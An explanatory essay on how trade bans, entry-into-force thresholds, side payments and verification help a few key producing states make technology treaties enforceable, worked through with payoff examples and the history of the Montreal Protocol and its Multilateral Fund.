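# Technology Treaties and the Few Producing States That Make Them Enforceable

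## Why a few producers can decide whether a treaty works

States use treaties to limit things that endanger everyone, such as chemicals that thin the ozone layer, material for nuclear weapons, nerve agents and oil discharged at sea. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, called parties; all others are non-parties. No world government or other third party can enforce it. The economist Scott Barrett built an early theory of environmental treaties on that fact in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Each government must therefore judge for itself that joining and complying is better than staying out.

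The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy ozone, is the standard example of a treaty that worked. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is the standard example of one that failed, because its limits on greenhouse gases did little to slow emissions. The difference is partly due to who makes or uses the dangerous goods. When a handful of states account for most of the production or use, their agreement can be enough to bring in the rest, and their refusal can make the treaty fail. A key producing state is one that makes or uses so much of a controlled good that a treaty cannot work unless that state takes part. Proposals to limit advanced artificial intelligence by treaty rest on similar reasoning, because a few firms in a few states make the chips it runs on.

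### Free riding and leakage

Suppose ten states share a risk. Each can cut its contribution to the risk at a cost of 5, and every cut gives each of the ten states a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and pays 5, for a net gain of 5. A state that cuts alone receives 1 and pays 5, for a net loss of 4.

Cutting leaves a state worse off even when the other nine cut, because it would get 9 by holding out and only 5 by joining them. Economists call it free riding when a state benefits from others' cuts without making its own. All ten governments face the same choice, so nobody cuts and everybody gets zero.

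Participants at a 1988 conference in Toronto concluded that the world should cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to meet that target. None did, as Barrett (2008) recounts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, and by 2004 global emissions had risen 32%.

A state large enough to gain more than 5 from its own cut will make the cut whatever the others do, though most states are not that large. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) gives this incentive as a reason why a dominant power may find it worthwhile to lead.

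When treaty members close factories, production may also move to states outside the treaty. This shift, known as leakage, can offset the members' cuts. If outsiders replace a quarter of every cut, a cut that would have brought each state 1 unit of benefit brings only 0.75, and the state that made it also loses business to competitors.

### What a treaty has to achieve

According to Barrett, an effective climate treaty must get states to join and comply while requiring large emissions cuts. The same requirements apply to treaties on other shared risks.

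States participate in a treaty by joining it, but they may then fail to comply with its rules. A state that stays out is not bound by those rules, so it cannot break them. Members may also leave, and *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, drawing on a survey by Hovi and colleagues, treats the incentive to remain in a treaty separately from the incentives to ratify it and to comply.

Large cuts are required because states can easily achieve perfect compliance with a treaty that changes nothing. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states generally comply with their treaties, but argued that high compliance often reflects treaties that require little more than states would have done anyway. Barrett adds that tightening one requirement tends to shift free riding to another. For instance, if negotiators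 add stiff penalties, governments may ask for looser limits to avoid ever facing those penalties.

Treaty drafters have four main tools:

- A **non-party trade ban** obliges parties not to trade the controlled good, or related goods, with states outside the treaty.
- An **entry-into-force clause** sets how many states, or what share of production or use, must ratify (formally accept) the treaty before it binds anyone.
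- A **side payment** is money, technology or another benefit that makes joining or complying worth a state's while.
- **Verification** means the declarations, inspections and measurements by which parties check one another.

### How a trade ban tips the balance

If we add a trade ban to the example of the ten states, an outsider loses 1 for every member that refuses to trade with it. We assume for now that the members lose nothing from the ban.

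| Other states already in | Result of joining | Result of staying out, no ban | Result of staying out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 0 |

Without the ban, staying out is the better choice in every row of the table. With the ban, an outsider's trade losses offset the benefits it gets for free, and joining becomes the better choice once five other states have joined. The remaining states then join too, and once all ten are in, the ban no longer applies to anyone.

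Getting five states to join is difficult because when nobody has joined there is no ban to fear, and the first state to join still loses 4. An entry-into-force clause deals with this by binding nobody until six states have ratified. An early signer then risks nothing, because it has no obligations unless six ratify, and at that point each does better inside the treaty than outside. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, asked why governments that know they will be tempted to free ride agree to constrain themselves in this way. In their model, states choose such a clause and some of them then join the treaty, which would explain why most environmental treaties contain one.

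Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested the idea on students at two German universities, who played in groups of five. The players could keep trade separate from the shared good, or link the two so that those who did not contribute lost trade with those who did. In the harder version, linking benefited the players only if about four of the five contributed. When any single player could impose the link, all 20 groups tried it, but fewer than half made it work. When the link needed four votes to take effect and bound the players who voted for it, three-quarters of the groups tried it and succeeded.

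The clause caused delays, and only 40% of those groups adopted the link at the first vote. But groups without a clause rarely recovered from a failed attempt. The binding commitment seems to have mattered more than the vote, since a non-binding majority vote did no better than letting one player decide. All the players were alike, though, so the experiment helps us understand the clause but provides little evidence about large producers.

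States also differ in what restraint costs them, and the threat of the ban can make it worthwhile to offer a reluctant state a side payment. If one of the ten faces a cost of 11, joining leaves it at −1 even with the other nine inside, while staying out leaves it at zero. It therefore stays out unless somebody pays it more than 1. The other nine can afford that, because its cut is worth 9 to them together. Without the ban, joining would also mean giving up a free ride worth 9, so the state would want more than 10, which exceeds what the others would gain.

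Some scholars trace such high costs to the firms that stand to lose business, and think free riding gets too much of the blame. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the political scientist Jessica Green calls the capture of politics by fossil-fuel interests "the first order problem" in climate policy. Both explanations can be true. A government under pressure from a strong industry will act as if its cost were 11 when the country would bear only 5, and a treaty may then have to offer something to the firms as well as to the state.

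### Why supply counts for more than numbers

So far we have counted every member equally, which is unrealistic. Losing the only source of something its industry needs hurts a country much more than losing trade with six small customers. We can instead set an outsider's loss at 10 times the members' share of supply. Ordinary states again give up 5 by joining and get 1 back, so they are better off joining when staying out would lose them more than 4, which happens once members hold more than 40% of supply.

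When the penalty for staying out depends on the members' share of supply, three states holding 80% can impose a loss of 8 on an outsider, which gives every other state reason to join. If the penalty depended on the number of members, the same three states could impose a loss of only 3, too little to persuade anyone to join. The other seven states hold 20% of supply, so together they can impose a loss of just 2.

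The three still need the others to follow, because if they alone cut, each gives up 5 and receives 3, a net loss of 2. Their share of supply can also let each of them block an entry-into-force clause. If each holds about 27%, a clause requiring 75% of supply gives any one of them a veto, because the other nine states together hold only 73%.

Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, call a group whose joining brings in everyone else a "tipping set". Such a group exists in their model if joining gets cheaper as more states join, while the cost of staying out does not fall and eventually exceeds the cost of joining. The states that belong in it are those whose joining most changes the others' calculations. A state can have that effect as a major supplier or as a large market. When the United States moved to unleaded petrol, Japanese and European carmakers that exported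 there had to build engines for it. A substitute for lead also existed by then, so other countries had little left to pay for beyond converting their refineries.

In one of their examples, there are ten players, and the reward for staying out rises from player one to player ten. If player ten joins, player one follows, then player two, and so on. If player ten later leaves, the others leave in reverse order. Even when everyone else has joined, player ten gets 9.1 outside and 9 inside, so the player on whom the arrangement depends is also the one that needs a further inducement to stay.

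In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) estimated how much the founding group matters for climate policy by simulating a club whose members charge a common carbon price and penalise imports from outsiders, who may retaliate. With the European Union and the United States as founders, every country joins at a carbon price of up to $53 a tonne, and global emissions fall by 18.6%. If China is also a founder, the price can reach $89 and emissions fall by 28.0%. A stronger founding group therefore allows the treaty to require more of everyone, which bears on Barrett's requirement of large cuts. Border taxes on the carbon in traded goods, with no offer to lift them for states that joined, reduced emissions by only a further 1.3%.

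### Where the pressure fails

The club simulation assumes that members will impose the penalties. In practice the ban hurts them too, since they lose customers and the outsiders may retaliate. If each broken trade link lowers both sides' payoffs by 1 in the original head-count example, a state gains from joining only once seven others have joined, instead of five. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, retaliation always pushes the tipping point above half of the other states.

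Barrett also warns that threats usually become less believable as they become more severe. His example of a successful trade threat was a narrow one. In 2003, after the World Trade Organization ruled against US tariffs on steel, the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including Florida citrus. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. By Barrett's account, that retaliation would have harmed only its target, whereas exporters who must refuse their own customers also lose sales. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) uses a model to suggest that a state has most power over another when the target depends heavily on one supply chain and the state cutting it off earns its income from many, so it can better bear the loss.

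The ban also loses force if outsiders can supply themselves or one another. The rule of 10 times the share is too simple here because it treats every percentage point alike. According to the IMF's *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), power rises steeply as control nears 100%. A target has almost no alternative when the other side controls 95% of an input, but it has real ones at 85%. The article argues that an alternative provider with even 10% of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to resist much of the coercion. Its main case is financial services, and goods may behave differently. Still, if three states hold 80% of supply and the remaining 20% is for sale to outsiders, their threat could be worth far less than the 8 that the rule gives.

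Producers' power to enforce a treaty depends as much on time as on market share. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points to the cost of switching suppliers, the stocks that buyers hold and the years it takes to build new capacity. A buyer outside the treaty with large stocks can wait, and a ban gives it a good reason to start building its own capacity.

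Finally, a state can join the treaty to escape the ban and then carry on as before. Barrett therefore wants trade restrictions to cover members that disobey as well as states that never join, but parties can only punish breaches they detect. In the head-count example, a state that cheats secretly among nine honest members gets 9, instead of the 5 it would get by complying. If discovery triggers the full ban, which takes away 9, cheating stops being worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is above 4 in 9, or about 44%. If inspectors are less likely than that to catch a cheat, the parties need a heavier penalty and must convince the cheat that they would impose it.

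## The 1987 ozone treaty and its ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol combined a trade ban, an entry-into-force clause and concessions to poorer states. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed it, agreeing to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards. They also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with states that did not join.

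### How the main producers came to agree

CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and in the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, proposed that the gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. In their account, the chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen and is then free to repeat the reaction, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. The amount of harm does not depend on where the CFCs are released.

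American companies and consumers reacted first. The household-products firm Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned them in non-essential aerosols. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Most European governments did not, and producers such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for spray cans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the American chemical company DuPont, reports that US manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. The ban also left them with more capacity than they needed.

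International negotiations began in 1981 and soon stalled. The United States proposed limits on particular uses of CFCs, starting with aerosols, a use it had already given up. The European Community preferred to limit production capacity, which would have let its firms keep selling CFCs to aerosol makers. Each side proposed the limit that would disrupt its own industry less. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore committed governments only to research and cooperation, and set out procedures for adding binding rules later.

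Two months later, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Existing models had predicted slow thinning over many decades, and none had forecast a hole. Researchers still disagreed about whether chlorine had caused the loss, but the discovery revived public pressure for controls.

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, with more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, then changed its position. In a statement sent with a letter of 26 September 1986, it maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, but said it would be prudent to limit them worldwide and backed a treaty to do so. It added that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years if there were an incentive, which neither the market nor regulators had yet provided.

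The American government had its own reason to want a treaty. In June 1987 the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet-level advisory body, warned President Ronald Reagan that without one, Congress and the courts might force the United States to cut CFCs alone. Acting alone would not save the ozone layer and would put American firms at a disadvantage abroad. Several departments still wanted less strict terms. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified papers, Reagan overruled opponents in his cabinet, and Secretary of State George Shultz blocked other agencies' attempts to weaken the treaty.

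That spring, the two sides still disagreed about how large the cuts should be. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Position Paper, UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987) records the Community's opening offer as a 20% cut within six years of the treaty taking effect. Reagan approved a freeze, followed by a 20% cut and then a further 30% cut. He also gave up a claim to credit for the 1978 aerosol ban, because the State Department expected the claim to deadlock the talks. Other governments had already rejected it, pointing out that the United States was still the largest consumer. The European position softened too. Britain, the main opponent of controls in the Community, handed over the Community's presidency, which left Germany, Denmark and Belgium to lead the negotiations, as Dugoua (2023) recounts in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*.

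### Who used CFCs in 1986

*Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review of the treaty's first decade by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists 1986 consumption of CFCs and halons for twenty states and regions. Halons are a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The tonnages below are weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys, and the shares are of the total for the twenty states and regions.

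| State or region | 1986 consumption (weighted tonnes) | Share of the twenty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 364,000 | 32% |
| European Community | 343,000 | 30% |
| Japan | 135,000 | 12% |
| Russia (then part of the Soviet Union) | 129,000 | 11% |
| China | 46,600 | 4% |
| Canada | 23,200 | 2% |
| South Korea | 11,500 | 1% |
| India | 2,390 | 0.2% |
| Twelve others | 92,200 | 8% |

The first four accounted for 85% of the total. The figures are also a rough guide to where firms made CFCs, because transport was expensive relative to the price, so producers built their plants near large markets. Maxwell and Briscoe counted fewer than half a dozen major producers in the industry. An agreement among a few governments, each dealing with one or two large firms, could therefore cover most of the world's supply.

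### What each party had to cut

The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) prints the original text. Each party had to freeze its consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. States that made CFCs had to limit production on the same timetable, but could exceed each limit by 10 to 15% of their 1986 output, mainly to supply developing countries. Three halons were subject only to a freeze, which started later. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these substances a head could delay all these steps by ten years.

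The limits applied to the weighted total of a basket of chemicals, so a party could choose which ones to cut first. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has a weight of 1.0, and CFC-113, a solvent used in electronics, has a weight of 0.8. A country that used 60 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 had a weighted total of 60 + 40 = 100. To get down to 50, it could stop using CFC-113 and use 10 tonnes less CFC-12. Halons, which were used in fire extinguishers, had a separate basket, so a party could not cut them instead of CFCs.

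This flexibility mattered because governments did not know in which uses the chemicals would be easiest to replace. The US Defense and Commerce departments wanted to exempt CFC-113 from the first automatic cut because the armed forces had no substitute for it. Electronics firms later replaced it faster than DuPont had expected, by cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or changing the process so the boards needed no cleaning.

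Limiting both production and consumption settled the old dispute between the United States and the Community. A limit on production alone would have let a country close its plants and import CFCs from a non-party, while a limit on consumption alone would have let producers keep their plants running for export. The treaty measures consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments did not have to track every refrigerator and spray can. Barrett gives this limit as one reason the treaty suffered little leakage.

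From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption. Suppose a country made 100 tonnes in 1986, sold 20 of them to a state that later stayed outside the treaty, and imported nothing. Its 1986 consumption was 80 tonnes. From July 1993 it could produce up to 80 tonnes and consume up to 64.

- **If it could still subtract all exports**, it could make 80 tonnes, sell 16 to the outsider and keep 64 at home. It would comply exactly.
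- **Under the 1993 rule**, the same output and sales would count as consumption of 80 tonnes, which is 16 over the limit. To go on selling 16 tonnes to the outsider, it would have to cut production to 64 and leave only 48 for its own users.
- **If the customer joined the treaty**, the country could subtract the 16 tonnes again and go back to making 80.

The rule imposed an accounting penalty on rich producers that sold to outsiders but did not forbid the sales, so exporters had a commercial reason to persuade their customers to join the treaty. In 1990 the parties agreed to ban those exports outright, which made the penalty largely redundant.

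### Starting the treaty and tightening it

For the treaty to take effect on 1 January 1989, Article 16 required ratification by at least eleven states or regional organisations that together represented at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The U.S. State Department's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a cable to all American diplomatic posts, explained that the threshold was meant to share the economic burden fairly among the major users.

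Some American officials had wanted a much higher threshold. Days before the final conference, a Los Angeles Times (1987) editorial reported that the administration was demanding a rule under which states with 10% of world production could block the treaty. The administration argued that the rule would protect American firms from competitors whose governments failed to ratify. The newspaper urged it to drop the demand because, under the rule, every producing country would have to approve before anything could happen. If production followed the consumption figures above, Japan and the Soviet Union would each have gained a veto.

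No state quite had a veto under the two-thirds threshold. The states in the table other than the United States held 68% of the total, so the treaty could have entered into force without it only if practically all of them had ratified. Much the same was true of the Community. Mexico ratified first, in March 1988, followed by the United States in April, Japan in September and the Soviet Union in November. Together with Canada, they accounted for about 58% of the total. The Community and most of its members ratified only in the second half of December, which took the share to about 88% and brought the treaty into force on schedule.

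The founders expected the science to change, so they made the cuts easy to revise. The parties can adjust the size and timing of cuts in chemicals already on the list. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, an adjustment passes if two-thirds of the parties voting support it and those supporters account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision then binds every party after six months, including those that voted against it. The double majority meant that an adjustment opposed by some parties still needed support from both big users and smaller states. Reagan's advisers had unanimously favoured giving the large producers and consumers extra weight.

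Cancelling the final step to 50% was harder still, because it required the votes of two-thirds of the parties, and those voting for it had to account for two-thirds of all the parties' consumption. On the 1986 figures, the United States accounted for about 36% of the large founding parties' consumption, enough to block a cancellation by itself.

In practice, the parties have made adjustments by consensus. They agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries up to the end of 1995. Adding new chemicals takes an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. A party that does not ratify an amendment counts as an outsider for trade in the chemicals the amendment adds, so the trade ban also pressures existing members to accept new controls.

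### The steps of the trade ban

Article 4 governs trade with non-parties. American negotiators wanted it to protect parties from a competitive disadvantage, give other states a reason to join, and keep factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. The Commerce Department opposed trade restrictions unless American industry had no other protection. Negotiators later disagreed about whether the main purpose had been to increase participation or to stop production from moving.

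The restrictions were to come in stages:

1. **The chemicals.** Parties had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties by January 1990. The original text banned exports to non-parties only for developing-country parties, from 1993, and the parties later extended that ban to everyone.
2. **Products containing them.** CFCs inside a finished product did not count towards a party's consumption, so an outsider could have sold them in the form of refrigerators. The parties drew up a list of such goods, which took effect in May 1992 and gave them a year to ban imports from non-parties. It covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pre-polymers, which are ingredients for making foam.
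3. **Products made with them.** Within five years, the parties had to decide whether they could also restrict goods that producers had made using CFCs but that no longer contained any. Circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents and flash-frozen food were examples.

The parties never used the third option. Their expert panel reported in 1993 that some products carried traces of the chemicals that laboratories could detect only at great expense, and that electronics cleaned with them carried no detectable trace. Because the number of products was also enormous, the panel concluded that the cost of testing would far outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer. The parties accepted its advice at their meeting in Bangkok that year.

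Other paragraphs required parties to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and to refrain from new subsidies, aid or insurance for exports that would help non-parties make the chemicals. Equipment for recycling CFCs or developing alternatives was exempt.

Non-parties could also escape the import bans if they followed the treaty's limits and submitted data to prove it. The bans therefore penalized states that kept using CFCs freely, rather than every state that had not signed. This made the bans easier to defend under world trade rules, which generally forbid import bans and discrimination between trading partners. A World Trade Organization member outside the treaty could still have complained, but none had by 1997.

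Barrett argues that the threat was believable because members gained by carrying it out, since refusing goods from outsiders kept production from moving to those countries and protected members' own firms. He adds that members never had to impose the restrictions. This overstates the legal position, because the import ban on CFCs applied from January 1990. His claim is more accurate for the years after the main producers had joined. In 1997 only 24 states remained outside the treaty, none of them a significant producer or consumer, and the OECD found very few documented cases of firms moving plants to escape the controls.

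American diplomats began using the threat within a month of the signing. The State Department asked its embassies in newly industrialising countries to report any plans for new CFC plants, discourage such investment, and make sure planners understood the treaty's implications, including the shrinking market for CFCs. Tunisia, for instance, had said in Montreal that it intended to build a plant to supply its region.

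### South Korea's decision to join

South Korea attended the Montreal conference but did not sign. Its case shows how a trade threat could work on a country increasingly able to supply itself. South Korean firms met 36% of the country's demand for ozone-depleting chemicals in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and the OECD thought they could probably have met all of it. Losing access to foreign CFCs would soon have mattered little. Early estimates also put the cost of switching to substitutes well above the aid the country could expect.

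South Korea could not easily replace its foreign customers. It exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and its main markets, the United States and Europe, were both in the treaty. South Korea joined in 1992.

The threat to most of those exports came from an option the parties never used, which was to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them. A circuit board cleaned with CFCs contains none when it leaves the factory, so the 1992 product list did not cover it. The threat would have been much weaker once the experts advised against restricting such goods, but they did not do so until 1993, after South Korea had joined. A government planning its export industry in 1991 could not have known that the restriction would prove unworkable, and it had a great deal to lose if it guessed wrong.

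The OECD also cautions against giving the trade ban all the credit. South Korea had at least six other reasons to join:

- public concern about the ozone layer;
- the prospect of financial help;
- technical cooperation on substitutes;
- the ten-year delay for developing countries;
- pressure from exporters, who wanted their customers inside the treaty;
- signals from multinational companies that they were abandoning CFCs.

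The study does not separate the effects of these motives, which cannot be done from a single country's decision. Joining also did not immediately reduce South Korea's consumption, which was 15% higher in 1994 than in 1986. The treaty's delay for developing countries allowed this increase.

Despite the threat of a trade ban, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990, even though the treaty offered them a ten-year delay in complying. India and China would join only if they received money.

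### Whether producers would have cut anyway

Rich countries may have signed the treaty because they already intended to make the cuts. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested that possibility on the reductions countries made in the late 1980s. The reductions fitted a model in which each government considers only its own costs and benefits and takes the actions of others as given, which economists call Nash behaviour. Sandler and Murdoch's earlier working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that national income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the differences between countries. If they are right, the 1987 targets required little that governments would not have done by themselves.

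The data behind this result are disputed. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that many of the emissions figures were estimates rather than reports from governments. The estimation method seems to have created part of the link between income and emissions cuts. When he repeated the analysis with figures countries had reported to the United Nations, he rejected the relationship the original paper had found.

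Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that governments in the 1980s could respond only to the data they had at the time. They also warned that the United Nations figures include stockpiles, which could distort the apparent cuts of major producers. Their first point is fair about what governments knew of each other's behaviour. But if the estimates themselves tied cuts to income, the link between the two is weak evidence of why anyone made the cuts.

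The test also covers only the years before the treaty took full effect. In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) estimated how CFC production varied with income in about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988. From this they projected that, without the treaty, production would have tripled over the next fifty years. Production tended to fall once income per person passed about $16,000 in 1986 prices, so most of the growth would have come from poorer countries. That is a long projection from thirteen years of data, and cheaper substitutes might have appeared. Still, both findings can be true, since rich states may have been ready to make early cuts while the treaty prevented much larger increases elsewhere.

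DuPont's support raises a related doubt, because the company expected to profit. Its two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and their inflation-adjusted price had barely moved in more than a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. The substitutes would also be harder to make, which would keep out smaller competitors. Refrigerator makers could absorb the higher price because the coolant was a small part of their costs, but they would not pay it while CFCs remained available. DuPont therefore needed governments to restrict CFCs before it could sell the substitutes. Barrett notes that the firms that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes.

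This interest made a treaty easier to reach, but a treaty was still needed. DuPont had stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely. It wanted all producers to face the same limits, and its support depended on assurances that European rivals would gain no advantage. It also preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while American regulators and environmental groups wanted ten. The company moved faster as the scientific evidence grew stronger. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported the company's own analysis, which found that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even if every party met the Montreal targets early.

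The profits were also smaller than DuPont had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall from rising CFC prices and limited some of the substitutes, while electronics firms switched to methods that needed no DuPont product.

Another version of the objection is that firms already had substitutes and were waiting for the right moment to reveal them. European producers suspected this in 1986. Dugoua tested the idea by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 potential substitutes and comparing the counts with those for industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% and articles by about 500% relative to the comparison group. A second statistical method gave smaller increases, of about 135% and 180%. Patenting climbed gradually over several years. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them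 as soon as the treaty was signed.

Chemists had known of many of these molecules for decades, and one was already in large-scale production. But they did not know how toxic most of the others were, how to make them cheaply or how to adapt equipment to them. Companies could achieve the early cuts by recycling CFCs and wasting less, but replacing them in refrigerators and air conditioners took new research. Dugoua concludes that governments set the 1987 target at roughly what industry thought it could manage, and that later research made a complete phase-out affordable enough to negotiate. By 1994 consumption had fallen by 88% in the European Union and 85% in Japan, compared with the 50% cut their governments had accepted in Montreal.

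## The ozone fund and the policing of later producers

According to the OECD review, China's consumption of CFCs and halons nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, to 90,900 weighted tonnes, more than twice the European Union's, and India's nearly tripled, to 7,000 tonnes. The treaty allowed both increases while rich countries were cutting their use. The founding members still had to bring in the next large producers, pay them to stop and find out whether they had stopped.

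### Why India and China stayed out

Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, put developing countries' share of ozone-depleting chemicals at less than 16%, although they had more than three-quarters of the world's people. During their ten-year delay, the treaty let them raise their use to 0.3 kilograms per person. At that ceiling, India and China, with about two billion people between them, could have used 600,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the world used in 1986.

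The delay did little to attract them because it postponed the cost of switching without reducing it. A country that spent those ten years building CFC plants and refrigerator factories would then have more to replace. A study for the British government's aid agency estimated that compliance would cost India $1 billion between 1990 and 2010. It also projected that, without restrictions, India's use of the chemicals would double by 1996 and reach four and a half times its 1990 level by 2010.

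The trade ban was also weaker against these two countries than against South Korea. Both made their own CFCs, so losing foreign supplies would have hurt them less, and most of the expected growth was in refrigerators and air conditioners for their own people. At a London conference in March 1989, China's delegation attacked the treaty as unfair, and both governments held out for money.

### The bargain in London

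The United States at first opposed any fund, which Gallagher attributes to fear of setting a precedent for other, more expensive environmental problems. As late as May 1990, the American delegation argued that the money should come from the World Bank's existing funds. The United States changed its position the following month, a shift that the Los Angeles Times' *Conferees Optimistic About New Ozone-Layer Controls* (1990) described as removing a key obstacle to a stronger treaty. The parties added a line to the preamble saying that the sums required were predictable. Gallagher reads this as an attempt to keep the fund from becoming a model for addressing global warming.

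In June 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund with $160 million for its first three years. The total would rise to $240 million if other large developing countries, understood to mean India and China, joined. China joined in June 1991, which added $40 million, and India followed in 1992.

Besides money, India asked for a treaty clause obliging Western firms, which owned most of the substitute technology, to share it. According to The Hindu, which cites the memoir of the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, industrialised countries saw this demand as "environmental blackmail". The demand failed after China softened its position, and India obtained a weaker protection. The amended treaty acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply depends on receiving the money and technology. A country that falls short because it has not received them can ask the parties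 to hold off on the usual compliance procedure. India took this to mean that it did not have to stop making CFCs if the technology never came.

In August 1990 the Indian government told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1990), that joining would cost the government nothing because the international fund would cover the extra costs to manufacturers and users.

The OECD credits the fund with bringing in India and China, and the trade restrictions with making membership worthwhile for almost every other country once those two had joined. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, also traces the treaty's success to the fund and the terms for transferring technology. The fund, the new CFC deadline and the prospect of wider trade bans all came within a few years, so nobody can measure their separate effects. But India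 and China had stated their price for joining in advance, and they joined after the others agreed to pay it.

### How the fund works out what to pay

The fund covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra costs a country bears by following the treaty. It does not pay for factories that a company would have built anyway. To illustrate the fund's method with invented figures, suppose a factory makes 100,000 refrigerators a year, using 50 tonnes of CFCs in their insulation and cooling circuits.

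| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New foaming and gas-charging equipment | $700,000 |
| Less the part that adds capacity | −$200,000 |
| Dearer chemicals for one year, at $2 a refrigerator | +$200,000 |
| Less savings on waste and maintenance | −$50,000 |
| Incremental cost | $650,000 |

The grant is $13 for each kilogram of CFCs the factory stops using. The fund caps this figure, and the cap for household refrigerators was $13.76, so the project would just qualify. If a company from a developed country owned 30% of the factory, the fund would deduct 30% of the grant and pay $455,000. Without that deduction, the parties would be subsidising multinational firms that could afford the change themselves.

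Some costs fall outside the formula. The fund helps a factory buy substitute chemicals, but it does not compensate a country for importing more expensive refrigerators made without CFCs. Gallagher also warned that the fund might pay factories to switch to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and that the parties might then ban those too. Both happened, and the fund now pays to replace HCFCs.

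An Executive Committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves each project, by consensus if possible. Gallagher describes the voting rule in the amended treaty as two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of each group. If all fourteen vote, a proposal needs ten votes, with at least four from each group. The OECD describes a stricter rule that requires two-thirds of each group, or five out of seven. Under either rule, neither donors nor recipients can allocate the money without votes from the other group.

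The London meeting extended the same principle to the treaty's cuts. Adjusting the cuts now requires a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others, so the largest users lost the extra weight the 1987 rules had given them.

### From $160 million to $695 million

| Period | Agreed funding |
|---|---|
| 1991–93 | $160 million, plus $80 million for India and China |
| 1994–96 | $510 million |
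| 1997–99 | $540 million |
| 2024–26 | $965 million |
| 2027–29 | $695 million |

Money came slowly in the early years. Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* reports that France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands had fallen behind on their payments for 1991 and 1992 and were reluctant to promise more. In Down To Earth's *The phase continues*, India complains that it had received little more than $10 million towards a phase-out it expected to cost the fund $2 billion. Spending later picked up, and according to Down To Earth's *The road ahead*, the fund had allocated $570 million to projects in more than 100 countries within its first decade, with China the largest recipient and India the second.

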